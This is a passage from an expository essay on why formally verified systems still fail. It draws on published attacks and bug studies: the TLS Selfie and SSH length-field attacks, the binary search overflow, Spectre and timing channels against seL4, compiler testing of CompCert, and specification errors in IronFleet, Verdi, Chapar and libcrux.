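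None of the proofs caught this attack. *Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3* (2019), written by a co-author of one of the analyses, explains why that team's two kinds of model missed it. The symbolic models had a weak specification. Authentication counted as correct if it took place between holders of the key, so a client that authenticated itself to itself met the definition. The computational models, which treat messages as bit strings, included the assumption that each key belonged to exactly one client and one server. The TLS standard contained no such restriction, and real networks need not satisfy it, so the team had "inadvertently" built one of the remedies for the attack into the model.

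The same article defends the analyses, arguing first that the attack hardly matters in practice, because a client connected to itself will receive data that makes no sense to it and the session will collapse. Second, the analysts had more urgent work. Earlier versions of TLS had suffered attacks such as Logjam, Triple Handshake and POODLE, which exploited weak cryptography and badly defined protocol states and could compromise whole sessions. The proofs were meant to rule out these classes of attack, and some did so even for a machine that runs TLS 1.2 alongside TLS 1.3. Third, every study stated which message flows and attacks it covered, and none claimed to exclude Selfie.

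The first point is true of a web browser but less so of the peer-to-peer networks that Drucker and Gueron had in mind, where both sides accept the same requests. Suppose Alice's and Bob's backup servers each ask the other to keep a copy of new files. If Alice's request were reflected back to her server, it would store a second copy on its own disk and report that Bob has it. The second point is persuasive as an account of priorities. The third is hard to reconcile with the admission that the restriction on keys was inadvertent, since declaring an assumption requires being aware of it.

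The tools could find the attack. Bhandary, Zieglar and Nicholas (2021), in *Searching for Selfie in TLS 1.3 with the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer*, used a program that tries to enumerate every essentially different way a protocol can run. Once they let a pair of hosts use one key in either role, the program found the reflection attack and verified two of the proposed remedies. It also found a known impersonation attack that is possible when a whole network shares one key.

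### SSH and the length field

Administrators use SSH to log in to remote machines. In 2002 Mihir Bellare, Tadayoshi Kohno and Chanathip Namprempre analyzed how it encrypts packets. Wei Dai had just shown that an attacker in the right position could tell which of two chosen messages an SSH packet contained. Bellare and colleagues confirmed that SSH failed this strict test and proposed several small modifications. They proved on paper that, with each modification, an attacker cannot tell the two messages apart, even if he can submit other ciphertexts and see the receiver's decryptions.

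In the proofs, decryption is a single step. The receiver takes a complete ciphertext and returns either a message or an error symbol, which is the same for every kind of failure.

A real receiver cannot work like this, because data arrives in a stream and the receiver must find where each packet ends. SSH puts the packet length in the first four bytes of each packet and encrypts them to hide packet boundaries from eavesdroppers. The receiver decrypts the first block, reads the length, waits until that many bytes have arrived, and only then checks the integrity code. Until that check, it acts on data that an attacker may have supplied.

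In 2009 Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, turned this into a way of reading encrypted data. SSH mostly used cipher block chaining, which mixes each block of plaintext with the previous block of ciphertext before encrypting it. To decrypt block i, the receiver computes

pᵢ = cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ D(cᵢ)

where D is the block cipher's decryption function. The attacker records a ciphertext block c\* that he wants to read, along with the block before it, b. Later he sends c\* as the first block of a new packet. If the last block on the connection was a, the receiver computes a ⊕ D(c\*), whereas the plaintext the attacker wants is b ⊕ D(c\*). The two differ by a ⊕ b, which he knows. Anything he learns about the first result therefore tells him the same about the second.

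The receiver treats the first 32 bits of its decrypted result as a packet length. The attacker then sends random blocks one at a time and counts them. Once that much data has arrived, the receiver checks the integrity code, finds it wrong and closes the connection, so the attacker can work out the length from the count. This always works against a receiver that accepts any length, though it takes about 2²⁷ (134 million) blocks on average.

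OpenSSH, which with its derivatives made up over 80% of SSH installations, checked the length first to stop attackers from tying up the server with huge packets. These checks reduced the work the attack required but also made it less likely to succeed. A length had to lie between 5 and 2¹⁸. A random 32-bit number falls in that range with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁴, or 1 in 16,384, and only if its first 14 bits are all zero. OpenSSH sent an error message if this check failed, but closed the connection without one if the check passed and the remaining length was not a whole number of blocks. The attacker could tell these cases apart, so he knew when he had recovered 14 bits. Guessing the 14 bits would succeed just as often, but he would not know when a guess was right.

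With 16-byte blocks, a random length passes both checks with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁸, or 1 in 262,144. If it passes, the attacker counts the blocks sent before the connection closes, which takes at most 2¹⁴ blocks. Suppose the length field decrypts to 1,036. Adding the field's own 4 bytes and subtracting the 16 that have already arrived leaves 1,024 bytes, so the connection closes after 64 more blocks and the integrity code. The attacker works backward from that count to 1,036, and from 1,036 to 32 bits of the original plaintext.

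Albrecht and colleagues tested the attack on a virtual network. Against a server they had modified to pass the first check about one time in four, they reliably recovered 32 bits. Against the unmodified server they recovered 14 bits several times, but never saw the 1-in-262,144 case in the time they had. A failed attempt ends the connection, so a real attacker needs a program that keeps reconnecting and sends the same secret, such as a password, in the same place each time. An attacker who injects the block at the right moment can then recover 32 bits of the secret in at most 16,400 (2¹⁴ + 2⁴) connections. In its first advisory, OpenSSH complained that it had received no detailed technical description and could not properly assess the impact.

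More important for the proofs, the attack also works on one of the variants that Bellare and colleagues had proved secure. In that variant each packet starts with a fresh random block, which the sender transmits openly, so the attacker can choose the block himself. If OpenSSH had adopted the variant in the obvious way, he could have told two chosen messages apart every time, which the theorem rules out. He would choose the messages so that moving a block produces an impossible length for one and an acceptable length for the other, then watch whether the connection closes.

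The theorem still holds for the receiver it describes. Bellare and colleagues knew that decryption could fail in several ways, but their model gives the attacker the same error symbol for every failure and omits the length field. Making real error messages identical would not fully solve the problem, because the time a reply takes can show which step failed. Albrecht and colleagues note that another textbook remedy, encrypting first and then computing the integrity code over the ciphertext, has a general proof of security but would leave SSH open to the same attack if the length were still encrypted.

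Paterson and Watson (2010) say in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption* that the attacks "partially invalidate" the earlier analysis. The word "partially" is fair because three of the proposed variants resisted the attack. One of them uses counter mode, in which the receiver decrypts each block with a keystream that depends on the block's position, so a block replayed elsewhere decrypts to bits unrelated to the original plaintext. Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre had already written the internet standard for using this mode in SSH, and OpenSSH 5.2 made it the preferred choice. The fix thus came from work based on the flawed model, but resisting one attack did not prove it secure. Paterson and Watson supplied that proof, using a new model in which decryption depends on the data being decrypted, as it does when a receiver reads a length field.

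### The dispute over provable security

By the time of the SSH attack, cryptographers had been arguing for several years about how much such theorems are worth. In *Another look at "provable security"*, Koblitz and Menezes (2007) examined several typical results. In some they thought the formalism agreed with common sense, and in others they found intuitive but convincing reasons to reject the conclusion it suggested. They also argued that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics often has limited relevance to cryptography and frequently leads to confusing and misleading papers.

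The journal put the article online in January 2006. Goldreich (2006) replied later that year in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*. He wrote that it "feels ridiculous to answer such a claim" and accused the critics of philosophical errors and of misunderstanding a quarter of a century of theoretical research.

The protocol attacks partly support both the defenders and the critics of security proofs. Nobody found an invalid step in the WPA2 or SSH proofs, and the SSH analysis led to a better protocol, which is evidence against the idea that proofs have little relevance. But a reader who took "provably secure" as a description of the software would have been misled, just as the critics warned. Koblitz and Menezes later reviewed fifteen years of such critiques in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* and grouped many of their examples under "deficient protocol descriptions" and "inadequate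 definitions". The straight-line model of WPA2 would fit under the first heading, and the single error symbol in the SSH proof under the second.

Albrecht and colleagues take a position in between. They see great value in provable security, but they quote Bellare and colleagues' remark that it was possible to "fix the security of SSH at low cost" and ask how anyone can know that a change does fix it. One answer is to publish the differences between the model and the software as part of the result. Martin Albrecht and Kenneth Paterson have since done this with other co-authors for the messaging service Telegram (Albrecht, Marekova and colleagues, 2025). They proved the security of the key exchange between Telegram's apps and its servers, working from the client's source code as well as the written specification, and documented where their description of the protocol differs from the real one.

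## Processor behavior that proofs leave out

A proof about a program also depends on a model of the machine that runs it. Binary search, a short routine that textbooks use to teach proof, shows how easily that model can be wrong. It looks for an item in a sorted array by comparing it with the middle element and discarding the half that cannot hold it. Jon Bentley proved a version correct on paper in *Programming Pearls* (1986) and then tested it. Joshua Bloch, a software engineer at Google, reported in *Extra, Extra* (2006) that Bentley's program contained a bug. The version Bloch had written for Java's standard library had the same bug, which remained there for about nine years before it broke somebody's program.

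The faulty line computes the middle position:

mid = (low + high) / 2

Bentley's argument takes the result to be the average of the two positions, rounded down. That is true of mathematical integers. But an ordinary Java integer has 32 bits and cannot exceed 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. A sum slightly above that limit wraps around to a negative number, 2³² less than the true value. Suppose the array has 1.5 billion elements and the item is near the end:

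| Step | low | high | low + high, as computed | mid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,499,999,999 | 1,499,999,999 | 749,999,999 |
| 2 | 750,000,000 | 1,499,999,999 | −2,044,967,297 | −1,022,483,648 |

The true sum in step 2 is 2,249,999,999. An array has no negative positions, so a Java program stops with an error, and the result in C is unpredictable. Writing the line as low + (high − low) / 2 avoids the large sum and gives 1,124,999,999. Bloch also proposed a correction for C, but it needed correcting in 2008 because it still added two signed numbers, and the C standard does not define what happens when such a sum overflows.

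Bloch concludes that programmers must test a program as well as prove it correct. Bentley did test his, but nobody in the 1980s would have tried an array of a billion elements. A proof over 32-bit integers would have worked better, because it would have required Bentley to show that low + high never exceeds 2³¹ − 1, which is impossible without a limit on the array's length. Proofs can easily account for overflow because processor manuals and language standards describe integer arithmetic, but these documents give much less detail about how long an instruction takes.

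### What the seL4 proofs cover

An instruction-set architecture, or ISA, is a processor maker's description of each instruction and its effect on registers and memory. Programs written to the ISA should run on any chip that implements it, however the chip works inside. The verified kernel seL4 relies on this description.

A kernel decides which programs may use which parts of memory. For seL4, machine-checked proofs show that the C code implements an abstract specification. Further proofs show that this specification enforces three security properties, which a list of caveats published with seL4 summarizes:

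- integrity: no program writes where it has no authority to write;
- confidentiality: no program reads where it has no authority to read;
- non-interference: suitably configured components stay isolated, except along permitted channels.

*seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel* assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code and hardware were correct. Later work compared the compiled binary with the C code, and the seL4 Foundation says users of that version no longer have to trust the compiler. The full set of proofs applies only to particular processors and configurations, and at one stage it covered a single 32-bit Arm platform.

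According to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, the model leaves out cache consistency and the management of the TLB, a small store of recent address translations. The proofs assume that the assembly code handles these correctly, that the hardware "works as advertised", and that cache and TLB management do not affect the kernel's behavior. The proofs also exclude about 1,200 lines of boot code. These omissions are reasonable for checking whether the kernel computes the right result. For example, a cache is supposed to make memory faster without changing what a program reads from it.

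### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018 researchers disclosed two groups of attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, that use caches to steal data. Both exploit speculative or out-of-order execution, in which a processor works on later instructions before it has determined whether they should run. It discards the results of any that should not have run.

Suppose a program contains the following line, which checks that x is a valid position before using it:

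if x < length, then y = table[64 × array[x]]

One Spectre attack goes like this:

1. The attacker repeatedly supplies valid values of x, so the processor's branch predictor comes to favor the path on which the check succeeds.
2. The attacker pushes *length* out of the cache, then supplies an x that points beyond the array to a secret byte, say 83.
3. While waiting for *length* to arrive from memory, the processor follows the predicted path. It reads 83 and loads position 64 × 83 = 5,312 of the table into the cache.
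4. The check fails and the processor discards y. Registers and memory are as they would have been if it had never followed the path, but the table entry is still in the cache.
5. The attacker measures which entries are quick to read, or which of its own data the new entry displaced, and learns that the byte was 83.

In Meltdown, the attacker's own program tries to read the kernel's memory directly, which the processor forbids. On vulnerable chips, most of them made by Intel, the instructions after the read could use the forbidden value before the processor enforced the ban. As in Spectre, those instructions left a trace in the cache.

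The processor complies with the ISA in both attacks. It discards the forbidden result, and the ISA does not cover the cache entry. Ge, Yarom and Heiser (2018) call this paradoxical because manufacturers can claim that their hardware operates as specified, yet an operating system that relies on the specification cannot prevent leaks. Gernot Heiser, who leads the group behind seL4, paraphrased the manufacturers' position more bluntly to the news site ZDNet, in remarks repeated by Healthcare Innovation: "It's your problem the contract doesn't work for you."

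The seL4 confidentiality theorem also still holds. Its model contains registers and memory but no clock for an attacker to read, so the theorem does not cover the measurement in step 5. The people who wanted confidentiality presumably wanted it to hold against attackers who can measure time, too. Heiser's *Security needs a new hardware-software contract* says that seL4's assurance covers only "spatial isolation", meaning traditional memory protection.

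The developers already knew this, having measured timing channels on seL4 and published the results in 2014. *For Safety's Sake* (Heiser, 2018), accepted two months before the attacks became public, argued that the ISA was inadequate because it hides timing. Chip designers regard hiding timing as a feature because it lets them make a processor faster without breaking old programs. To defend against Meltdown, seL4's developers added an option that removes most of the kernel from the memory map while a user program runs on a 64-bit Intel machine, but closing timing channels in general takes more work.

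### Time protection

Ge, Yarom and colleagues argued in *Time Protection* (2018) that an operating system should prevent programs from affecting each other's timing, just as it prevents them from reading each other's memory. They implemented this in a version of seL4 and tested it on Arm and x86 processors. Slides for IFIP WG10.4 (2020), a working group on dependable computing, explain the three mechanisms the design combines.

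Cache coloring divides a shared cache between programs. Part of a memory page's address determines where in the cache its contents can go, and pages that compete for the same places have the same "color". The number of colors is the cache size divided by the page size times the number of ways, meaning the number of alternative slots for each address. A 1 MiB cache with 16 ways and 4 KiB pages has

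1,024 KiB / (16 × 4 KiB) = 16 colors.

If one program gets only pages of colors 0 to 7 and another only colors 8 to 15, neither can displace the other's data. The kernel needs coloring too, so each partition has its own copy.

Coloring does not work for the small caches inside a core. A 32 KiB cache with 8 ways has only one color. So the kernel flushes these caches and other state inside the core whenever it switches between programs that it must keep apart.

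The flush can leak information as well, because it takes longer if the previous program left more modified data to write back. To prevent this, the kernel records the time before the switch, does the flush, and waits until a fixed worst-case time has passed. The next program's start time then doesn't depend on what the previous program did.

These mechanisms need help from the hardware. On the processors that Ge, Yarom and Heiser examined, some channels stayed open even after the software had used every available flush instruction. They proposed an augmented ISA, whose main terms Heiser lists in *HW/SW Contract* (2018). Software must be able to partition or reset every shared resource, programs that run at the same time must have separate partitions, and each reset must take a constant or bounded time. Programs from different security domains therefore could not share a core's hardware threads,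 which many processors use to run two programs at once. Because RISC-V is an open ISA, researchers could try this out on it. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022) added an instruction called fence.t, which clears vulnerable state and makes the switch time independent of what ran before. The researchers built three versions on an open-source processor and ran an experimental seL4 on it.

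A proof might seem to require an exact timing model of the chip, which manufacturers do not publish. Heiser, Klein and Murray argued in *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) that it doesn't. Suppose a program's running time is

t = f(own state, reset state)

where f is some unknown but deterministic function. If the kernel has partitioned or reset everything f depends on, then t cannot reveal another program's secret, whatever f is. In 2023 Buckley, Sison and colleagues formalized time protection in a way that connects it to seL4's existing information-flow proofs. The work was still going on in September 2026, when Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, brought users at the seL4 Summit up to date.

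Even a finished proof of time protection would not rule out every Spectre attack. Time protection closes the cache channel that Spectre uses to get data out of one security domain and into another. It does not stop speculation, so it cannot protect a secret from an attacker's code running in the same domain. The proof would also apply to a real processor only if the model included every piece of hardware state that affects timing.

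### Constant-time code

Cryptographers have an older defense that does not depend on the kernel. Under the constant-time rule, a secret must not affect which branches a program takes, which memory addresses it uses, or the operands of any instruction whose duration depends on its operands. Despite the name, the program may take longer on longer messages, as long as its timing does not depend on the secret.

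This can be a precise specification. Let T(p, s) be the sequence of instructions and memory addresses that a program uses on public input p and secret s. The program is constant-time if, for every p and every pair of secrets s and s′,

T(p, s) = T(p, s′).

The function T is a leakage model, which defines what an attacker can observe. An early leakage model, the program counter security model of 2005, included only which instructions ran. Adding memory addresses to the model also rules out cache attacks in which a secret selects a table entry.

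To follow the rule, programmers replace branches with arithmetic. Suppose a program needs the value a if a secret bit is 1 and c if it is 0. It makes a mask m that is all ones in the first case and all zeros in the second, then computes

r = (a AND m) OR (c AND NOT m).

If a = 1010 and c = 0110, the same instructions set r to 1010 when m = 1111 and to 0110 when m = 0000.

A compiler may undo this work. If it detects that m has only two possible values, it may insert a branch to make the code faster. The output is the same, so the compiler is still correct by the usual definition, but T now depends on the secret. Daniel, Bardin and Rezk reported in *Binsec/Rel* (2020) that compilers had introduced constant-time violations into programs that another tool had correctly verified at an earlier stage of compilation. Developers can avoid the problem by verifying the final binary or by using a compiler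 proven to preserve the constant-time property.

The Hertzbleed attack, which Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues published in 2022, works even if the binary is constant-time, because it breaks the assumption that equal numbers of cycles take equal time. Modern processors adjust their clock frequency to stay within limits on power and heat, and some data take more power to process than others. Three billion cycles take one second at 3.0 GHz but only about 0.97 seconds at 3.1 GHz. A program can therefore run the same instructions in the same number of cycles for two secrets and still finish sooner for one of them. The researchers recovered keys over a network from constant-time implementations of SIKE, a key-exchange scheme. To test a guess about part of the key, they chose inputs that would make the calculation produce long runs of zeros, which use less power, if the guess was right.

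GoFetch (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) exploits a prefetcher in Apple's M-series processors. A prefetcher loads data into the cache before the program uses it, usually by extrapolating from the addresses the program has already used. Apple's also examines the data and, if a value looks like a memory address, may load whatever is at that address. The attacker supplies an input that makes an intermediate value look like an address only if a guess about the key is correct, then checks the cache to test the guess. The program never uses that value as an address, so it does not appear in T. The prefetcher may still load from it, which breaks the assumption that only the program's own accesses affect the cache. On the M3, software can turn the prefetcher off with a processor setting meant for secret data, but that setting doesn't affect the prefetcher on the M1 and M2.

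In each of these cases, T(p, s) = T(p, s′) still held for the code and leakage model the analysts had chosen. Constant-time programming is still worthwhile because it removes easier attacks, but a library's "constant-time" label describes how it behaves under a model of the processor, not necessarily on real hardware.

### Arm's confidential computing specification

A processor maker can reduce such uncertainty by publishing a formal specification and verifying it. Arm has done this for part of its Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), which lets a customer run software in the cloud without trusting the cloud provider's operating system. *Verification of the Realm Management Monitor ABI* (Vafeiadi Bila, 2024) explains that the provider's system still manages the customer's resources but no longer has the right to read or change them. Arm calls each protected environment a realm. Firmware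 called the Realm Management Monitor (RMM) controls the realms, so an error in it could expose all of them.

Arm specifies each RMM command largely through formal preconditions and postconditions. Engineers translated the specification into the language of the theorem prover HOL4 and validated the resulting model. They also proved that the commands preserve an invariant, a condition that must hold before and after every command. To check the C code, they generated small test programs that each assume a command's preconditions, run the command on arbitrary inputs, and assert its postconditions. The model checker CBMC then searched for an input that would make an assertion fail.

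Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Components of Arm Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC*, repeated the exercise with a different model checker to see whether the existing guarantees could be trusted (Arm, 2024, accompanying slides). They found 23 new violations. A violation may come from a fault in the firmware, in the conditions, or in the test program that connects them, so the 23 are not necessarily all security holes. But they do show that problems remained after the first verifier had given a clean result.

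*Detecting Inconsistencies in Arm CCA's Formally Verified Specification*, a 2026 paper at the computer-systems conference ASPLOS, reports that the specification itself also had faults. A specification can contradict itself even when commands are proved to preserve an invariant. For example, one clause could require a failed command to leave a memory page unchanged, while another requires the command to clear the page. Both outcomes might preserve the invariant, but no firmware could satisfy both clauses. Contradictory preconditions would be harder to notice, because they would make the specification vacuous and the model checker would approve any code.

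### Fetzer's argument

In 1988, the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Communications of the ACM* that gaps between proofs and machines are unavoidable. His article, "Program Verification: The Very Idea", distinguishes two things that a proof of a program's correctness might be about.

A proof about a program can be about an abstract machine or a physical computer. An abstract machine has whatever properties its definition gives it. If the definition says that adding 1 to 2 gives 3, no experiment can show otherwise, so a proof about the machine can be conclusive. A physical computer is a causal system. People know how it behaves only from observation, and no finite number of observations guarantees what it will do next. A proof about a physical computer therefore needs empirical premises, and its conclusion is no more certain than they are. Fetzer concluded that program verification could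 not, even in theory, be a completely reliable guarantee of how a program will perform.

Ten computer scientists wrote to the magazine calling Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous." They complained in part that verification researchers did not make the claim he attacked. Cohn, who carried out the Viper proofs, made much the same distinction as Fetzer without giving up on verification.

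Fetzer's logic seems correct, and Spectre fits it well, because a proof about registers and memory did not cover the physical cache. But the argument applies equally to a bridge, whose engineers make useful calculations with an idealized model of steel. Engineers test steel, learn where the model fails, and improve it, and researchers can do the same with a model of a processor.

Arm publishes a machine-readable specification of its instruction set architecture, and Alastair Reid's team ran it against the tests that Arm uses for its own processors. Proof tools can now work from detailed Arm and RISC-V models instead of simplified ones written by hand. Testing also exposed a mistake in the PowerPC model used by CompCert, a verified compiler.

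Researchers are extending this approach to timing. A leakage contract specifies what a processor may reveal while it runs a program, and *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (2026) builds on several years of work on such contracts. Revizor, one of the tools it cites, tests real processors against a contract by generating random programs and running each on pairs of inputs that an attacker should not be able to tell apart under the contract. If the two runs leave different traces in the cache, the processor has violated the contract. Revizor can find leaks without access to the manufacturer's design.

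Such tests only partly address Fetzer's argument, because they check only the behavior someone chose to measure. A processor vulnerable to Spectre can pass every test of its registers and memory, and a test that measures only cache behavior will not detect Hertzbleed.

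## Specification errors in verified compilers, file systems, distributed systems and libraries

The mistake in CompCert's PowerPC model was an error in a specification. Testers of verified software have more often found faults in code outside the verification boundary, which nobody had specified. Such code needs tests or a proof of its own. More proofs may not expose an error in a specification, so someone has to compare the specification with the requirement, a published standard or another piece of code.

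### Testing a verified compiler

CompCert translates C programs into instructions for PowerPC, Arm and x86 processors. Its machine-checked proof shows that the instructions behave as the C program does, according to formal models of C and of the processor. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers with a program called Csmith.

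Csmith generates random C programs that print a checksum of their variables when they finish. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the checksums. If one compiler's checksum differed from the majority, that compiler was probably at fault. This works only if each program has a single correct result, so Csmith had to avoid the 191 kinds of behavior that the C standard leaves undefined and keep results from depending on the 52 kinds where the compiler may choose. In three years the team reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

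CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC mistranslated a function that returns the value of

−1 <= (1 && x)

The part in brackets is either 0 or 1, and −1 is less than both, so the function should return 1. CompCert's version returned 0, as it would if it compared the numbers as unsigned, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295. This bug and five like it were in the unverified front end, which prepares the C text for the later stages. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the verified part to include C's implicit conversions between number types.

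Two other bugs came from the specification. In both, CompCert produced an instruction like this one, which reserves 44,432 bytes of working memory for a function:

stwu r1, −44432(r1)

The real instruction has 16 bits for the number, which can hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. CompCert's model of the PowerPC set no limit, so in the model the instruction reserves 44,432 bytes as intended, and the correctness proof succeeded. The proof remains valid for a processor with a wider field. On a real PowerPC, cutting the number to 16 bits would turn −44,432 into 21,104 and move the stack pointer in the wrong direction.

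CompCert's model left out the limit because its developers assumed that the assembler, the tool that turns written instructions into binary, would catch any number outside it. The assembler did reject the number, so the user got a failed build instead of a faulty program.

By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no mistranslations, after about six CPU-years of testing. Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle stages, which optimize the program, of every compiler they tested except CompCert. This is strong evidence that the verified stages are correct, though the programs Csmith generated contained no floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or function pointers.

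### Code beyond the proof

FSCQ is a file system with a machine-checked proof that it handles crashes correctly. Its specification covers fdatasync, a call that forces a file's data onto the disk. Once the call returns, the data should survive a power failure. In 2018 researchers ran 300 small tests on FSCQ, each built around a single file operation, and simulated a crash after each one. In one test FSCQ lost data that the program had saved with fdatasync.

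An optimization in the binding that connects FSCQ's Haskell code to C caused the bug. The specification of fdatasync was right, but no proof covered the binding. The developers fixed the bug. *Finding Bugs in File Systems* (Kim, Xu and colleagues, 2020) reported 157 new bugs found with a different testing tool, including three in FSCQ and Yxv6, another verified file system.

Distributed systems, which spread their work over several machines, have more such connecting code. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi keep copies of a service in step when machines crash, using the protocols MultiPaxos and Raft. Chapar stores data under causal consistency, which means that nobody should see an effect while its cause is still missing.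 Over more than eight months, the researchers read the code, wrote test cases, and fed the systems faulty network and disk behavior. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Layer facing the operating system | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Verified protocols | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

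The shim is the layer that interacts with the operating system. The proofs assumed that it would behave in certain ways, and in each of the 11 cases it did not. Verdi, for example, saves a snapshot of its state after every 1,000 events. The shim erased the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost the data.

Chapar's servers sent updates to each other over UDP, a network protocol that may lose or duplicate packets, although Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network. The researchers showed the result with three clients:

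1. Client A stores "NA" under a key, then replaces it with "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under a second key.
3. The network delivers A's first update again, and a server applies it, restoring "NA".
4. Client C reads "Reply" under the second key but "NA" under the first.

Client C sees the reply but not the request that caused it. Chapar's developers answered that causal consistency holds if communication has the properties stated in their model. They are right, so the fault is in W, the assumptions about the world.

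One Verdi bug appeared when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. Another server would then run out of stack memory while listing the entries the first had missed. The function that made the list came from verified code and would have worked with unlimited memory. Fonseca and colleagues count this among the shim bugs because the limit is in the runtime, but it resembles the error in proofs of binary search that assumed unbounded integers.

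Nine of the 11 shim bugs made servers crash or hang. Verdi's and Chapar's proofs would not have ruled this out even if they had covered the whole program, because they dealt only with safety properties. These properties forbid wrong behavior, and a server that has stopped never gives a wrong answer.

The researchers searched for mistakes in the verified protocols and found none. They counted 12 protocol bugs in a year's bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, with at least one in each system. They caution against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems have many more features and users. The 12 were about 2% of the 555 bugs in the sample, while storage and management tools accounted for 70%, which suggests that a protocol proof would cover little of a mature product.

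A proof of a protocol also guarantees less than a proof of the code that implements it. The Raft protocol has a machine-checked proof, but most implementers work from its published description. In 2026, Lim and colleagues at Antithesis, which sells a testing service, reported bugs in every Raft implementation they had tested.

The worst bug described in detail was in HashiCorp Raft. Raft divides time into numbered terms, and each machine may vote for only one leader per term. The protocol assumes that a machine handles one message at a time, but HashiCorp's version handled some routine messages on a separate thread to save time. After a machine voted in term 286, the other thread could set its term back to an earlier number. When the machine reached term 286 again, it no longer had a record of its vote and could vote a second time. Antithesis's logs show two machines winning the election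 for that term. The bug doesn't affect the proof of Raft, which concerns a protocol in which this cannot happen.

### Specifications that accepted too much

IronFleet's library makes a group of servers act as one. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and a client that gets no answer will send its request again, so the server checks for repeated requests and carries out each request only once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this check by changing seven lines of code, and the altered server still passed verification.

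IronFleet's specification did not require the server to execute each request exactly once. Suppose a counter stands at 5 and a client asks the server to add 1, then repeats the request because the reply was lost. The original server leaves the counter at 6, but an altered version executes the request twice and leaves it at 7. The specification allowed both results. A machine-checked proof that combined it with the specification of IronFleet's sample counter confirmed that a single operation could leave the counter at any value.

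IronFleet's developers said they already knew that the specification did not guarantee exactly-once execution, but they did not consider this a bug. They had set out to prove linearizability, which means roughly that each operation appears to take effect at a single instant between the request and the answer. They understood this not to include exactly-once execution, and said the application using the library could filter out repeats itself. They added a comment to the source code to make this clear.

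Fonseca and colleagues replied that applications generally expect such a library to handle repeats, and that the omission had not been obvious to them when they read the specification. Both sides have a point. No theorem was false, and the released server did handle repeats. But IronFleet's developers had evidently thought the feature worth building into the library, and a later programmer could have broken it without any warning from the verifier. Fonseca's team also automated the experiment with a tool that disables pieces of code at random and reruns the verifier. Depending on the function, it took between 18 and 8,015 attempts on average to find a change that still passed verification.

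Chapar had a vacuous specification in one of its example clients, in which a user uploads a photo and then a post with the text "Uploaded". Anyone who sees the post should also see the photo, and a model checker was supposed to confirm this. But the programmer's check tested whether the *post* was empty, and it ran only when the post read "Uploaded", so it could never fail. The fix was to change one variable name so that the check tested the photo.

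### Proofs that nobody ran

IronFleet's three tool bugs cast doubt on whether a proof existed at all. The build program, NuBuild, ran the verifier on each source file and read its report. If the underlying prover crashed, the report mentioned the crash only after a summary that didn't count it as an error. NuBuild read only as far as the summary, so after a crash it accepted and built any program, even one that asserted something false.

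The second bug triggered the first: IronFleet's package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover could not start. The third bug made the verifier report success when a user on Linux or macOS interrupted it. None of the three bugs was in the part of the verifier that checks proofs.

Skipped checks also let wrong specifications survive in libcrux, a cryptographic library by the company Cryspen. Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) presents thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine are in unverified code. One of these caused decryption failures in the messaging service Signal, and another let a counter wrap around to zero, so that nonces repeated. Repeated nonces also made the attack on WPA2 possible. The other four vulnerabilities are in specifications and proofs. *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), by Kobeissi's firm Symbolic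 Software, describes three of these four.

The simplest is in the specification of ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on a secret key that is meant to resist quantum computers. The US government publishes it as the standard FIPS 203. ML-KEM works with numbers from 0 to 3,328 and saves space by storing some of them in only d bits. To recover an approximate value from a stored number y, it computes

Decompress(y) = 3329 × y / 2ᵈ, rounded to the nearest whole number.

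A program can round a division by N to the nearest whole number by adding N/2 before dividing and then rounding down. Decompression divides by 2ᵈ, so it should add 2ᵈ⁻¹. Cryspen's specification added 1,664 for every d. That is the right amount for compression, which divides by 3,329, and the author had apparently used it for both.

| d | y | Cryspen's specification | FIPS 203 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 832 | 0 |
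| 1 | 1 | 2,496 | 1,665 |
| 4 | 0 | 104 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 312 | 208 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

ML-KEM uses d = 1 for the bits of the message. Encryption adds noise, and decryption decodes any number from 833 to 2,496 as a 1 and any other number as a 0. The standard represents a 0 bit as 0 and a 1 bit as 1,665, both far enough from those limits that a little noise does no harm. The values in Cryspen's specification lie exactly at the limits, so a program that followed it would misread many bits.

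Cryspen's Rust code uses the right amount and agrees with the standard, so the error in the specification did not affect users. Symbolic Software slightly overstates the error by claiming that the specification and the standard disagree on every input. They do when d is 1, 4, 5 or 10. When d is 11, the specification's amount is too large by only 640, and the results differ for 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs.

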